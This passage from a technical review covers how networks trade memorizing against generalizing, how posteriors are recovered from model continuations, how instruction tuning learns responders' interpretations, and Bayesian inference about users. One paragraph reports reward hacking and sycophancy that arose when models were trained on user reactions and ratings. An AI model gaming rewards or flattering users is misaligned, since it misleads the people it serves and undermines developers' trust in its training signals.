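Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both effects as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They describe a network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictions. After N training steps on M tasks, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

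γ N^(1−α) ΔL(M) − log 2 · (K_mem(M)^β − K_gen^β).

ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the average training loss. K is the complexity of each predictor, estimated by compressing its program code and any data it needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

1. Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all M tasks, while the generalizing one needs only a short program, so the network generalizes.
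2. As N grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and eventually outweighs the complexity, so the network starts to memorize.
3. With more tasks, the table gets longer and the advantage in loss gets smaller, because a large sample of tasks resembles the full distribution. The switch therefore comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, regression and a classification problem, using 72 combinations of network and task settings with 11 training runs for each. With three constants fitted per combination, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including at training lengths and numbers of tasks left out of the fit. In regression the average R² was 0.97. This is strong evidence that the two predictors together describe these networks on familiar tasks.

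The evidence that complexity is the cause is weaker, because a program's compressed size may be a poor measure of how hard it is for a transformer to implement. In three settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalizing program by five to get a good fit. Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off using a different measure, a kind of effective parameter count. Their estimates for memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks but unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks.

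The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as long and saw no return to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues say the claim that this return will never happen has been refuted. In their regression runs where generalization persisted, the network moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster toward the memorizing one. They also produced the switch to memorizing with 256 and 512 urns, in runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, although it came later than the formula predicted.

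That shows that some apparent thresholds are only delays, but not that a network trained on 30,000 regression tasks would eventually memorize them. Under the formula, the delay can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. In practice, a threshold is best understood relative to a training budget. It also depends on network size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their smaller transformer raised its threshold.

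Raventós and colleagues call the general solution non-Bayesian because it is not the best answer under the training prior. Wurgaft and colleagues consider it Bayesian because it is the best answer under the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn, and they argue that a preference for simple solutions makes it reasonable to learn. This is a better defence than inventing a prior to fit the outputs, because the experimenters fixed both candidate priors before training. But it implies that minimizing the loss does not by itself determine which prior a network will use.

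### Reading a posterior from a network's continuations

All these comparisons use predictions, which do not determine a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues recover a posterior from a network's own continuations using a method called predictive Monte Carlo. Their simplest case is a transformer trained on sequences of zeros and ones, with each sequence generated by a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

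1. Give the network a prompt of 32 observations, of which 5 are ones.
2. Take its probability for the next observation, draw a zero or a one with that probability, and add the result to the sequence.
3. Repeat until the network has added 450 observations, treating each one as if it were real.
4. Calculate the share of ones in the whole sequence of 482. This is one sample of the coin's bias.
5. Start again from the original prompt, 1,000 times in all. The spread of the 1,000 shares approximates the network's posterior.

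Starting from an empty prompt gives the network's prior in the same way.

The method works because a Bayesian predictor updates on the values it generates. If the first few draws contain many ones, it raises the probability of further ones, and the share of ones settles higher than in other continuations. For an exact Bayesian predictor, the long-run shares across continuations follow the posterior distribution.

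Here the exact posterior is a Beta(6, 28) distribution, with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.064. The transformer's samples followed it closely, and those from the empty prompt followed the uniform prior. A predictor that gave ones a fixed probability of 0.18 at every step would agree with the Bayesian predictor on the next observation. But the share of ones would vary across its samples with a standard deviation of only about 0.017, so this test would distinguish the two.

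Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains, in which each item depends on the one before. For networks trained on four or eight tasks, the recovered priors were concentrated on those tasks. As the number of training tasks increased, the recovered posteriors shifted from the memorizing answer to the generalizing one. With an intermediate number, they approached the generalizing answer during training and later moved back toward the memorizing one. The threshold and transient generalization therefore appear in the networks' implicit posteriors as well as in their predictions.

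In the urn experiment, the threshold appeared only in the posteriors. The prompts were 16 observations long, compared with 255 in training, and Aswadi and colleagues note that the network stays closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. So a network that generalizes well from long prompts may still rely on its training tasks when it has little evidence.

### If a task is an intent

Raventós and colleagues suggest that their ideal distribution of tasks could be all the instructions an assistant should be able to follow. They also note that instruction datasets are expensive and cover only a few domains.

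Suppose a model was trained only on users who wanted errors fixed, a new style or a shorter text, and a user now wants a paragraph turned into a list of steps. A memorizing model gives this intent a prior probability of zero, so under Bayes' rule its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the user writes. Even if the instruction is "turn this into numbered steps", the model divides all the probability among the three intents from training and may confidently change the style. A generalizing model gives some prior probability to intents that did not occur in training, so a clear instruction can identify one.

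If language models behave like the small networks, a developer whose training data covers too few intents should add new intents rather than more examples of the old ones, which would make the model more specialized. Longer training on the same intents could also undo earlier generalization. Neither effect would show up in the model's loss on familiar intents.

The two kinds of model would probably differ most on short instructions. Carroll and colleagues note that the memorizing and generalizing predictors differ most when there are few examples, especially when the examples don't outnumber the unknown weights.

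But the toy tasks differ from language in several ways, most seriously in that human intents are open-ended. Every regression task is a list of eight numbers drawn from one Gaussian distribution, so "a task of the same general kind" has an exact meaning and a short formula covers all of them. Nobody has a comparable distribution over what people want. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that networks generalize because the general rule is simpler than a table of tasks. Intents have some structure of this sort, since a model that can shorten a text and make it formal might be able to do both at once. But a compact rule may not cover all intents, and where none exists, this reason to expect generalization doesn't apply.

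A regression prompt provides up to 16 examples with correct answers, whereas an instruction usually provides none. The toy networks also learned from scratch, while instruction tuning starts from a model pretrained on text about a vast range of human purposes. Their training tasks were all equally common, but some user intents are far more common than others. Pretraining could make generalization much easier, but these experiments do not measure its effect.

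We can't use the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks to estimate how many intents an instruction dataset needs. Even within eight-weight regression, the threshold ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tasks. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, and without a way to do that, nobody can count the intents in a dataset.

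## What instruction-response pairs teach

In the experiments on small networks, the hidden task generated each training target. The coin that produced the first tosses also produced the next one. Instruction data often lack this property because an annotator or a model writes the response after guessing what the user meant.

### Whose interpretation the network learns

Let r(θ | x) be the probability that a responder who sees instruction x takes it to mean θ. The responder doesn't know the user's actual intent, so once x is fixed, the response no longer depends on that intent. Each pair then occurs in the training data with frequency

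P(x, y) = P(x) Σ r(θ | x) P(y | x, θ), summed over θ,

and the response distribution with the lowest log loss is

Σ r(θ | x) P(y | x, θ).

This has the same form as the posterior predictive, but r(θ | x) replaces the posterior P(θ | x). Users' actual intent affects only P(x), the frequency of each instruction. Collecting more pairs therefore brings the network closer to what users want only if the responders interpret instructions correctly.

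Suppose responders take "clean up this paragraph" to mean error-fixing 95% of the time, a new style 4% of the time and a shorter text 1% of the time. The network then gives a light correction a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.86, when the right probability for users would be 0.70. Its expected log loss against what the 410 users wanted is about 0.69 nats, no better than if it assigned 0.5 to a light correction and 0.5 to everything else. A test on held-out pairs from the same responders would not reveal the problem.

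Conscientious responders can make the responses a less accurate record of what users want. The true posterior probability that a user wants errors fixed is 0.73, so a responder who wants to satisfy as many users as possible should fix the errors every time. If all responders do this, the responses won't reflect the 27% of users who wanted something else. To preserve the true proportions, responders would have to pick interpretations at random according to their probabilities, or happen to disagree with one another in those proportions. They can also hedge, for example by correcting the errors and adding a shorter version, but then the response doesn't come from any single interpretation.

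### InstructGPT's labellers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of what OpenAI told the people who wrote example responses for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. About 40 contractors wrote these responses for instruction tuning and ranked model outputs for preference training.

Ouyang and colleagues asked these labellers to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Under the guidelines for judging the final models, a helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it wrongly. For example, it shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game. If an instruction is too confusing, it should ask for clarification.

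Skipping unclear prompts, though sensible, removes the cases where inferring intent matters most, so the network has to generalize to them from clearer ones. Labellers still marked 5.1% of the instruction-tuning prompts as ambiguous.

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about which output was better 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Neither figure measures agreement with the user. Two labellers could agree because they misunderstood a prompt in the same way, or disagree about the outputs even though they understood the prompt identically. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended.

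Labellers wrote 11,295 of the instruction-tuning prompts, and customers wrote 1,430. For many of the labellers' prompts, the same person supplied an instruction and several example questions with answers, so the writer of the answers already knew the intent. But that intent was an invented task, so the prior and likelihood in such data describe contractors thinking up things to ask.

### Responses written by models

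Recent public datasets rely heavily on models to write the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes its prompts from collections of real conversations, pairs each with responses from two different models, and has three to five annotators, rather than the person who wrote the prompt, choose between them. In *TaP* (2025), models generate the prompts, the responses and the preference labels, so there is no user whose intent the responses could match.

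Human annotators who checked 300 of *TaP*'s prompts agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and model annotators did so more than 90% of the time. Humans and models agreed around 80% of the time or more, which *TaP* takes as a sign that the models' labels reflect human preferences. They may well, but the humans were judging prompts they had not written.

High agreement among annotators is not always desirable, either, and it can't show that they represent the users. Two users drawn at random from the 410 who wrote "clean up this paragraph" want the same thing only 59% of the time, whereas two responders who each choose among the interpretations with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% agree 90% of the time. *TaP*'s figures don't show that models are too uniform, because they average over all kinds of prompts, many of them presumably clear.

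A model that writes training responses has its own r(θ | x), learned partly from earlier responders, and passes it on to the next model. Outsiders can't easily estimate how far r(θ | x) departs from users' intents in commercial models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Chalkidis, which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were and how they trained them after 2022.

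### Learning from the person who asked

Users know better than anyone else what they meant, and they reveal some of it when they edit, rate or reply to a response.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied edits made by a language model playing the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as a preference for brief bullet points, that depended on the kind of article. The model being tuned had to work out from the article which preferences applied. This is close to amortized inference over intent, with edits as the training signal.

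When users corrected everything they disliked, fine-tuning on the edited summaries reduced the editing that later summaries needed from 0.95 to 0.54, measured relative to the length of the response. The same training barely helped (0.94 to 0.93) when users corrected only some of what they disliked each time. An edit comes from the user's intent, but it starts from the model's draft and may stop well short of what the user wanted. Misra and colleagues reduced the editing much further, to 0.21 and 0.36 for the two kinds of user, by also training the model to prefer the edited text to the draft. On emails, preference training alone did as well or better.

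Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used real users' follow-up messages. Their method works as follows:

1. Take an instruction x, the response y and the user's next message o.
2. Calculate the model's probability for each token of y, first given x alone and then given x and o together.
3. Train the model to make the tokens that gained probability more likely when it sees x alone, and those that lost probability less likely.

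If a user asks for "YES or NO", gets a full sentence and complains, training lowers the probability of the extra words. In Bayesian terms, the complaint narrows the posterior over intents, and training moves the model's first response towards what it would have written had it already seen the complaint. This only approximates Bayesian inference, because the method minimizes a Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the one in log loss. Even if follow-ups revealed users' intent perfectly, the model would not match the posterior predictive exactly.

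Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback, with modest gains. Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges responses to general instructions, and improved slightly on four other measures. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. When trained on an unselected sample, Qwen3-8B gained less on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse on the hard prompts.

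They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in the ordinary way on the responses in the same conversations, ignoring the follow-ups, and its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9. Older and weaker models had written many of those responses, which probably explains most of the fall. Users had also expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, and imitation teaches a model to copy responses whether or not the user wanted them.

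Other results are mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on users' feedback improved scores on MTBench, a benchmark of short conversations, but not on a harder benchmark. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains from reinforcement learning on real conversations when it measures performance user by user. A benchmark can easily miss such gains if its judge has no information about the user.

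Some direct evidence suggests that model judges miss problems users complain about. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

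The same judge model had also decided which problems counted as fixed. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where zero means agreement no better than chance), so the percentages are rough. But on errors the researchers had planted, where the human check agreed well, the judge still preferred the larger model's corrected response only 55% of the time. A judge who sees only the prompt has the same difficulty as a labeller.

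Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which was 47.9% of it. They consider a user's follow-up that a pasta recipe should be vegan, for example, useful for personalization but unsuitable for general training. This filtering makes sense if the aim is one best response for all users, but it discards useful evidence for learning a posterior. If a tenth of the people who ask for a pasta recipe want a vegan one, the model should learn that proportion.

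Ratings are easier to collect than edits or follow-ups, but they are weaker evidence of intent. A user who wanted errors in a paragraph fixed may give a thumbs-up to praise for it, so a good rating is weak evidence that the model understood the request. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users also have no obligation to rate consistently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model partly to get "Love" reactions. It received 28% more of them in live tests, but the training also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers didn't intend. In April 2025, an OpenAI update similarly made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, one change that may have contributed was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company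 as saying that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

### How much tuning adds to pretraining

The responders' interpretations matter less if the model knows how to interpret instructions before it is trained on their responses. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users.

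"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a base model with 65 billion parameters fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. These included answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wikiHow articles with their titles as the instructions, and 200 prompts that the researchers wrote and answered themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and usually preferred them to responses from the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. On 20 prompts whose format had no close match in the training data, 80% of the responses met the requirements, compared with 88% of a general sample of 50. The samples are small, but the model clearly did more than reproduce the tasks in its fine-tuning data.

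Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further by fine-tuning two smaller base models on the LIMA responses alone, with an empty string in place of each instruction. This can teach a model the general distribution of responses, P(y), but not which response belongs to which instruction. They also tried fine-tuning on full instruction-response pairs from a single narrow task. The table shows how often a language model judged each resulting model better than the same base model fine-tuned on both the instructions and responses in LIMA, where 50% would mean equal quality.

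| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone came close to full instruction tuning. This result barely depends on responses that restate the instruction, which could teach the model how the two are connected. Fewer than 10% of responses begin with such a restatement, and removing the restatements made almost no difference.

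Hewitt and colleagues found a better explanation in how base models rank responses. Untuned Llama-2-7B assigned the correct response a higher probability than the response to a random other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model can match responses to instructions, but it assigns a higher probability to other continuations, such as a list of further instructions, than to any response.

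In a made-up example, a base model given "clean up this paragraph" assigns probability 0.98 to text that isn't a response, 0.014 to a light correction and 0.006 to all other responses. Training then raises the probability of every response by the same factor until responses take up all the probability, so the light correction gets 0.70 and the other responses get 0.30. These are the correct posterior predictive probabilities, even though the tuning data contained no information about this instruction.

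Even a few hand-written rules that don't depend on what an instruction means can have some of this effect. Hewitt and colleagues combined Llama-2-7B with a short program that gradually raises the probability of ending the response, changes the probabilities of 15 tokens throughout, and penalizes repeated words. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model.

In a summary of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that about 78% of the tokens an instruction-following model chooses are also the ones the pretrained model ranks first. But he notes that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be hard to work out how to change the other 5%.

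### The variety of instructions

A small network trained on few tasks treats every new problem as one of them, but Hewitt and colleagues' models, tuned only on poems, wrote recipes when asked for recipes. They kept to the style of the tuning data mainly when the instruction resembled that data. Pretraining on varied text evidently prevents much of the narrowness seen in networks that learn from scratch, although tuning on chess games hardly helped models follow instructions.

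Variety in the examples still helps. Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller model on 2,000 examples from either Stack Exchange, where the questions vary widely, or wikiHow, where they are all how-to questions. ChatGPT graded the Stack Exchange version's responses as clearly more helpful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways, but they also found that adding examples without adding variety brought little benefit. These findings fit the task-diversity results for small networks.

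Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result on a larger scale. They tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and labellers rated the results slightly below a version tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations that labellers had written. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for. Here too, the effects of variety and resemblance to real use are hard to separate. None of these comparisons varies the number of distinct instructions while holding everything else fixed, so they don't establish how many a model needs.

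### Teaching inference or selecting it

Much of this is compatible with two accounts of instruction tuning. In the first, tuning teaches the model to infer what users want, so the model inherits the responders' interpretations, including the 0.95 for error-fixing. In the second, tuning selects an ability that pretraining had already produced, so the model's interpretation comes mainly from pretraining text and the responders' mistakes matter less. But pretraining text has its own prior over what people mean, which may not match the users' either.

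For clear instructions, the evidence favours selection. The LIMA results support this, and Kwon's probes could already distinguish two intents almost perfectly in base models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information tuning has to supply. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance, and estimates this length for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following when the program can use a pretrained model. Some programs of only a few kilobytes achieved strong performance. Often, though, reaching high performance took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes when the model had only been pretrained, but less than a kilobyte after post-training.

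Pretraining can give a model an ability that is still hard to use, and making that ability easy to use is a substantial contribution. A few kilobytes could hold a general rule, such as "when in doubt, change little", but not separate corrections for tens of thousands of ambiguous phrases.

Selection is a poorer description of what happens with harder skills. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples of a specific task, either mathematics or multi-step questions, improved a model on that task far more than the LIMA examples did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) finds that much of the difference tuning makes is stylistic, but that reasoning ability may be less superficial. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can either elicit capabilities or create them, because good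 enough demonstrations may teach a model things it would not have produced on its own.

Inferring intent could be partly a skill of this harder kind, and the experiments that favour selection barely test it. Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test measures whether a model can distinguish the right response from the response to an unrelated instruction, such as distinguishing a recipe from a computer program. Distinguishing a light correction of a paragraph from a shortened version is much harder, and giving each the right probability is harder still. Their main comparisons also used only the model's most probable token at each step, so they do not measure the probabilities of the alternatives.

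These early models may also not have ended training with accurate probabilities, whatever their source. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes through the data because human raters preferred the result, although the loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass. Zhou and colleagues also found that held-out log loss didn't track response quality, and chose among versions of the model by hand. A network trained past the minimum of its held-out loss no longer matches the responders' distribution as closely as it could, let alone the users'.

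Responders and pretraining probably both shape how a model interprets instructions, in a mixture that depends on the instruction. Since the poetry models kept to their training style mainly on similar instructions, responders probably have the most influence over common phrasings that resemble their examples, and pretraining has the most influence over other phrasings. A direct test would tune two copies of one base model on datasets that differ only in how often responders treat phrases like "clean up this paragraph" as requests to fix errors, say 95% and 73% of the time. If tuning teaches the interpretation, the two models should assign different probabilities to a light correction, and the difference should carry over to ambiguous phrases that neither dataset contains.

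## Whether language models update beliefs about users correctly

Most direct tests of a model's inferences about people use simulated users, because experimenters need to know what each user wants to check whether the model inferred it correctly. These tests also give the model several pieces of evidence about each user, whereas an ordinary request provides a single instruction. In these tests, the hidden variable θ is a lasting preference, such as a preference for cheap flights, rather than the intent behind one message.

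### Five rounds of flight choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user chose. For each feature, the user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or has no preference. Five levels for each of four features give 625 possible users, or 624 without the one who has no preferences. The user's preferences stay the same throughout, and the model never observes them. After each round, Qiu and colleagues also tested the model on 100 new sets of flights, without feedback.

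Exact Bayesian inference is feasible because there are only 624 possible users. A conventional program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with an equal probability for each user and shifts probability towards the preferences that fit the user's choice after each round.

Suppose only the user's attitude to price is unknown, and each of its five levels has a prior of 0.2. The user picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights. Users who prefer low prices, strongly or weakly, would always do this. Indifferent users would do it half the time, and users who prefer high prices never would. The posterior is therefore 0.4 for a strong preference for low prices, 0.4 for a weak one, 0.2 for indifference and zero for the rest. Later choices, such as whether to accept an extra stop for a lower fare, can distinguish the strong preference from the weak one.

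Qiu and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini. All did far worse than the Bayesian Assistant, and most improved little after the first round. This plateau is more informative than the low accuracy, because a model with a poor prior would start badly but catch up as evidence accumulated. These models did not catch up even over 30 rounds. Neither prompts for step-by-step reasoning nor purely numerical descriptions of the flights made a meaningful difference.

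Human participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users, also fell well short of the Bayesian standard. They did better than the small models and slightly worse than the larger ones, but unlike most of the models, they clearly improved from the first round to the fifth.

The models did much better with real users. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to choose flights. The models predicted their choices well after a single round but again failed to improve with more evidence. They probably did well so early because most people want cheaper flights, which makes their preferences fairly predictable. The models seem to have had a useful prior over what people want but to have made little use of evidence about the individual.

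### Teaching with guesses and with true answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on the task in two ways. Both used ten five-round interactions for each of the 624 users, or 31,200 recommendations. In Bayesian teaching, the model learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. In oracle teaching, it learned to recommend the flight the user chose.

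Models tuned with either Bayesian or oracle teaching improved from round to round and overtook the human participants and the larger untuned models. Accuracy on simulated users approached 80% after five rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. Bayesian teaching was consistently better than oracle teaching, even though only oracle teaching supplied the user's choice, which the models had to predict.

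The tuned models also did better than the originals on flights with up to eight features, on hotels, and on web shopping for real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in a particular size. A Bayesian Assistant is hard to build for shopping because the possible preferences are too many and too hard to specify. Bayesian teaching kept its lead, although the lead was smaller for shopping, where models trained directly on shopping data did better still.

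With human users, models tuned by Bayesian teaching again did better than those tuned by oracle teaching, but they beat the untuned models in only some model families. The tuned models also did better than the Bayesian Assistant, because people's choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences and the models handled this inconsistency better.

This experiment is good evidence that a network can amortize inference about users. The researchers did the exact calculation for a small problem and trained a network on the results, and the network then made better predictions on problems where the calculation is impractical. But the experiment shows that ordinary instruction tuning had not given these models the same ability.

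### Inside the tuned models

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal activations of Qiu and colleagues' models, concentrating on the versions of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker:

1. It makes the choices that a Bayesian would make.
2. It represents the quantities in Bayes' rule, such as the prior and posterior over the user's preferences.
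3. Its choices depend on those representations.
4. It turns its beliefs into choices by expected utility, which is how good each flight would be for the user, averaged over the posterior.

The table compares the two tuned versions. A belief here is a probability distribution over the user's preferences, which the researchers read from the activations with linear probes.

| Measure | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
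|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant's choice | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of the decoded posterior from the exact one (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy after inserting a belief from the same model | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy after inserting a belief from the other model | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement when a program applies expected utility to the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

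The untuned model's choices agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's about as often as chance would predict. Both tuned models answered as well after Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds as they did before, as a Bayesian should. When they chose wrongly, the model tuned by Bayesian teaching gave the assistant's least preferred flight an average probability of 17%, and the model tuned by oracle teaching gave it 26%.

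The probes could decode beliefs from both tuned models, mainly from the middle layers onwards, but not from the untuned one. Decoding beliefs doesn't show that the models use them, and more accurate decoded beliefs on a given case did not go with more Bayesian choices on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs directly. They averaged the activations from cases in which the user had, for example, a clear preference for low prices, and mixed this average into the activations for another user. They then checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The model trained by Bayesian teaching usually passed this test, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained by oracle teaching scored close to chance.

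The oracle-taught model's recommendations depend on beliefs to some extent, at least when the inserted signal is clear enough. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted beliefs from the other model, so their suggestion that oracle teaching produces a model that does not use its encoded beliefs is probably too strong. Inserting the oracle-taught model's beliefs into the other model lowered that model's score from 0.77 to 0.61, so the quality of the beliefs explains some of the difference between the two models' scores, but not all of it.

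When a program instead of the model turns beliefs into choices, the gap in agreement shrinks from 0.15 to 0.08 (last row of the table). By this measure, about half the gap comes from worse beliefs and the rest from how the model uses them.

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a model updates after every round or weighs all the evidence at the end. To find out which the model does, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the paths by which information moves between positions in the text. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, and to 0.68 when it could only weigh the evidence at the end. The model seems to rely more on weighing the evidence at the end, though neither method alone is enough to reach 0.84. It may not maintain a running posterior at all.

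### Why true answers teach less

The log-loss argument makes the advantage of Bayesian teaching puzzling. A user's true choice comes from the user's own preferences, so oracle teaching satisfies the premise that instruction data often violate. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, oracle teaching should lead to the posterior predictive, while Bayesian teaching should not, because the assistant names only one flight. If the evidence favours flight A over flight B by 60 to 40, a network that fits true choices perfectly gives the flights probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while one that fits the assistant's guesses perfectly gives 1 and 0.

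The experiments do not settle why the guesses work better. What follows is inference from how the two methods work.

The most likely reason is that true choices are a noisier target, and the networks had too few of them. In the 60-to-40 case, the assistant recommends flight A every time, so a single example identifies the better guess. The true choice is flight B 40% of the time. After five examples, there is a 32% chance that most of them favor the wrong flight, and after 25 examples the chance is still 15%. The 31,200 training recommendations cover many combinations of flights and past choices, so close repeats must be rare. If this explanation is right, the advantage of Bayesian teaching should shrink as the training data grows.

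The two methods also teach the model to give different answers. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which is not always the one the user is most likely to choose. Suppose the user cares only about price or only about speed, with equal probability. Flight A scores 1 for price and 0 for speed, flight B scores 0 for price and 1 for speed, and flight C scores 0.6 for both. The expected utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the assistant recommends C, although neither kind of user would choose it. A network that had learned perfectly from true choices would assign a probability of 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C.

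So even with unlimited data, a network trained by oracle teaching would sometimes disagree with the assistant, and the network's predictions would be better. This disagreement may account for some of the gap between 0.84 and 0.69. It may also account for some of the improvement when a program applies expected utility to the beliefs from oracle teaching, since the assistant also uses expected utility. But it can't explain why oracle teaching also did worse at predicting users' true choices, and noise and limited data remain the best explanation for that result.

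Instruction tuning has the same difficulty with noise. A typical dataset pairs an ambiguous instruction with a single response, which reflects one interpretation, and contains few closely similar examples. The derivation from log loss may be correct in the limit of unlimited data but poorly describe what a model learns from a realistic number of examples.

### Inferring a user's type without using it

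Models without special training also seem to infer more about users than they use. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One task used four types of film viewer derived from real ratings. The model received the average rating that each type gave each film, then 50 ratings from a new user, one at a time. It had to estimate the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Anonymous labels replaced the titles and genres so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the films.

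The correct prediction is the posterior predictive, which averages over the four types. A model with better beliefs about the type should therefore make better predictions, unless it averages badly.

The larger models were better at inferring the user's type but worse at predicting ratings. On a scale where 0 is an exact match with the Bayesian answer and 100 is the greatest possible distance, the largest Llama model had an error of 45 for the user's type, compared with 61 for the smallest. Its error for the predicted rating was 53, compared with 28 for the smallest. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Some error in the ratings was unavoidable because the models had only each type's average rating, while the exact calculation used the full distribution. But this was true of every model, so it does not explain why the larger ones did worse. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. When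 Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict tosses of a biased coin, the larger ones often gave probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justified.

In another task, simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms, played them down or reported them accurately. As messages accumulated, the strongest models came to assign a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but their errors in judging the case's urgency stayed roughly level. Telling a model which style it had rated most probable helped in several cases. This fits Kwon's finding that a network can carry information about intent without using it in its responses.

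### The martingale test

All these comparisons require a known Bayesian answer, but Falck and colleagues' martingale test uses only the model's own predictions. To pass, the model's predictions must stay the same on average after it generates observations and adds them to its prompt.

In Falck and colleagues' example, 50 of the 100 patients in a trial of a headache drug have reported their results. If a model first generates results for patients 51 to 99, its average prediction for patient 100 should be the same as if it had predicted directly from the 50 real results. If the average shifts, the model is treating its own output as new evidence.

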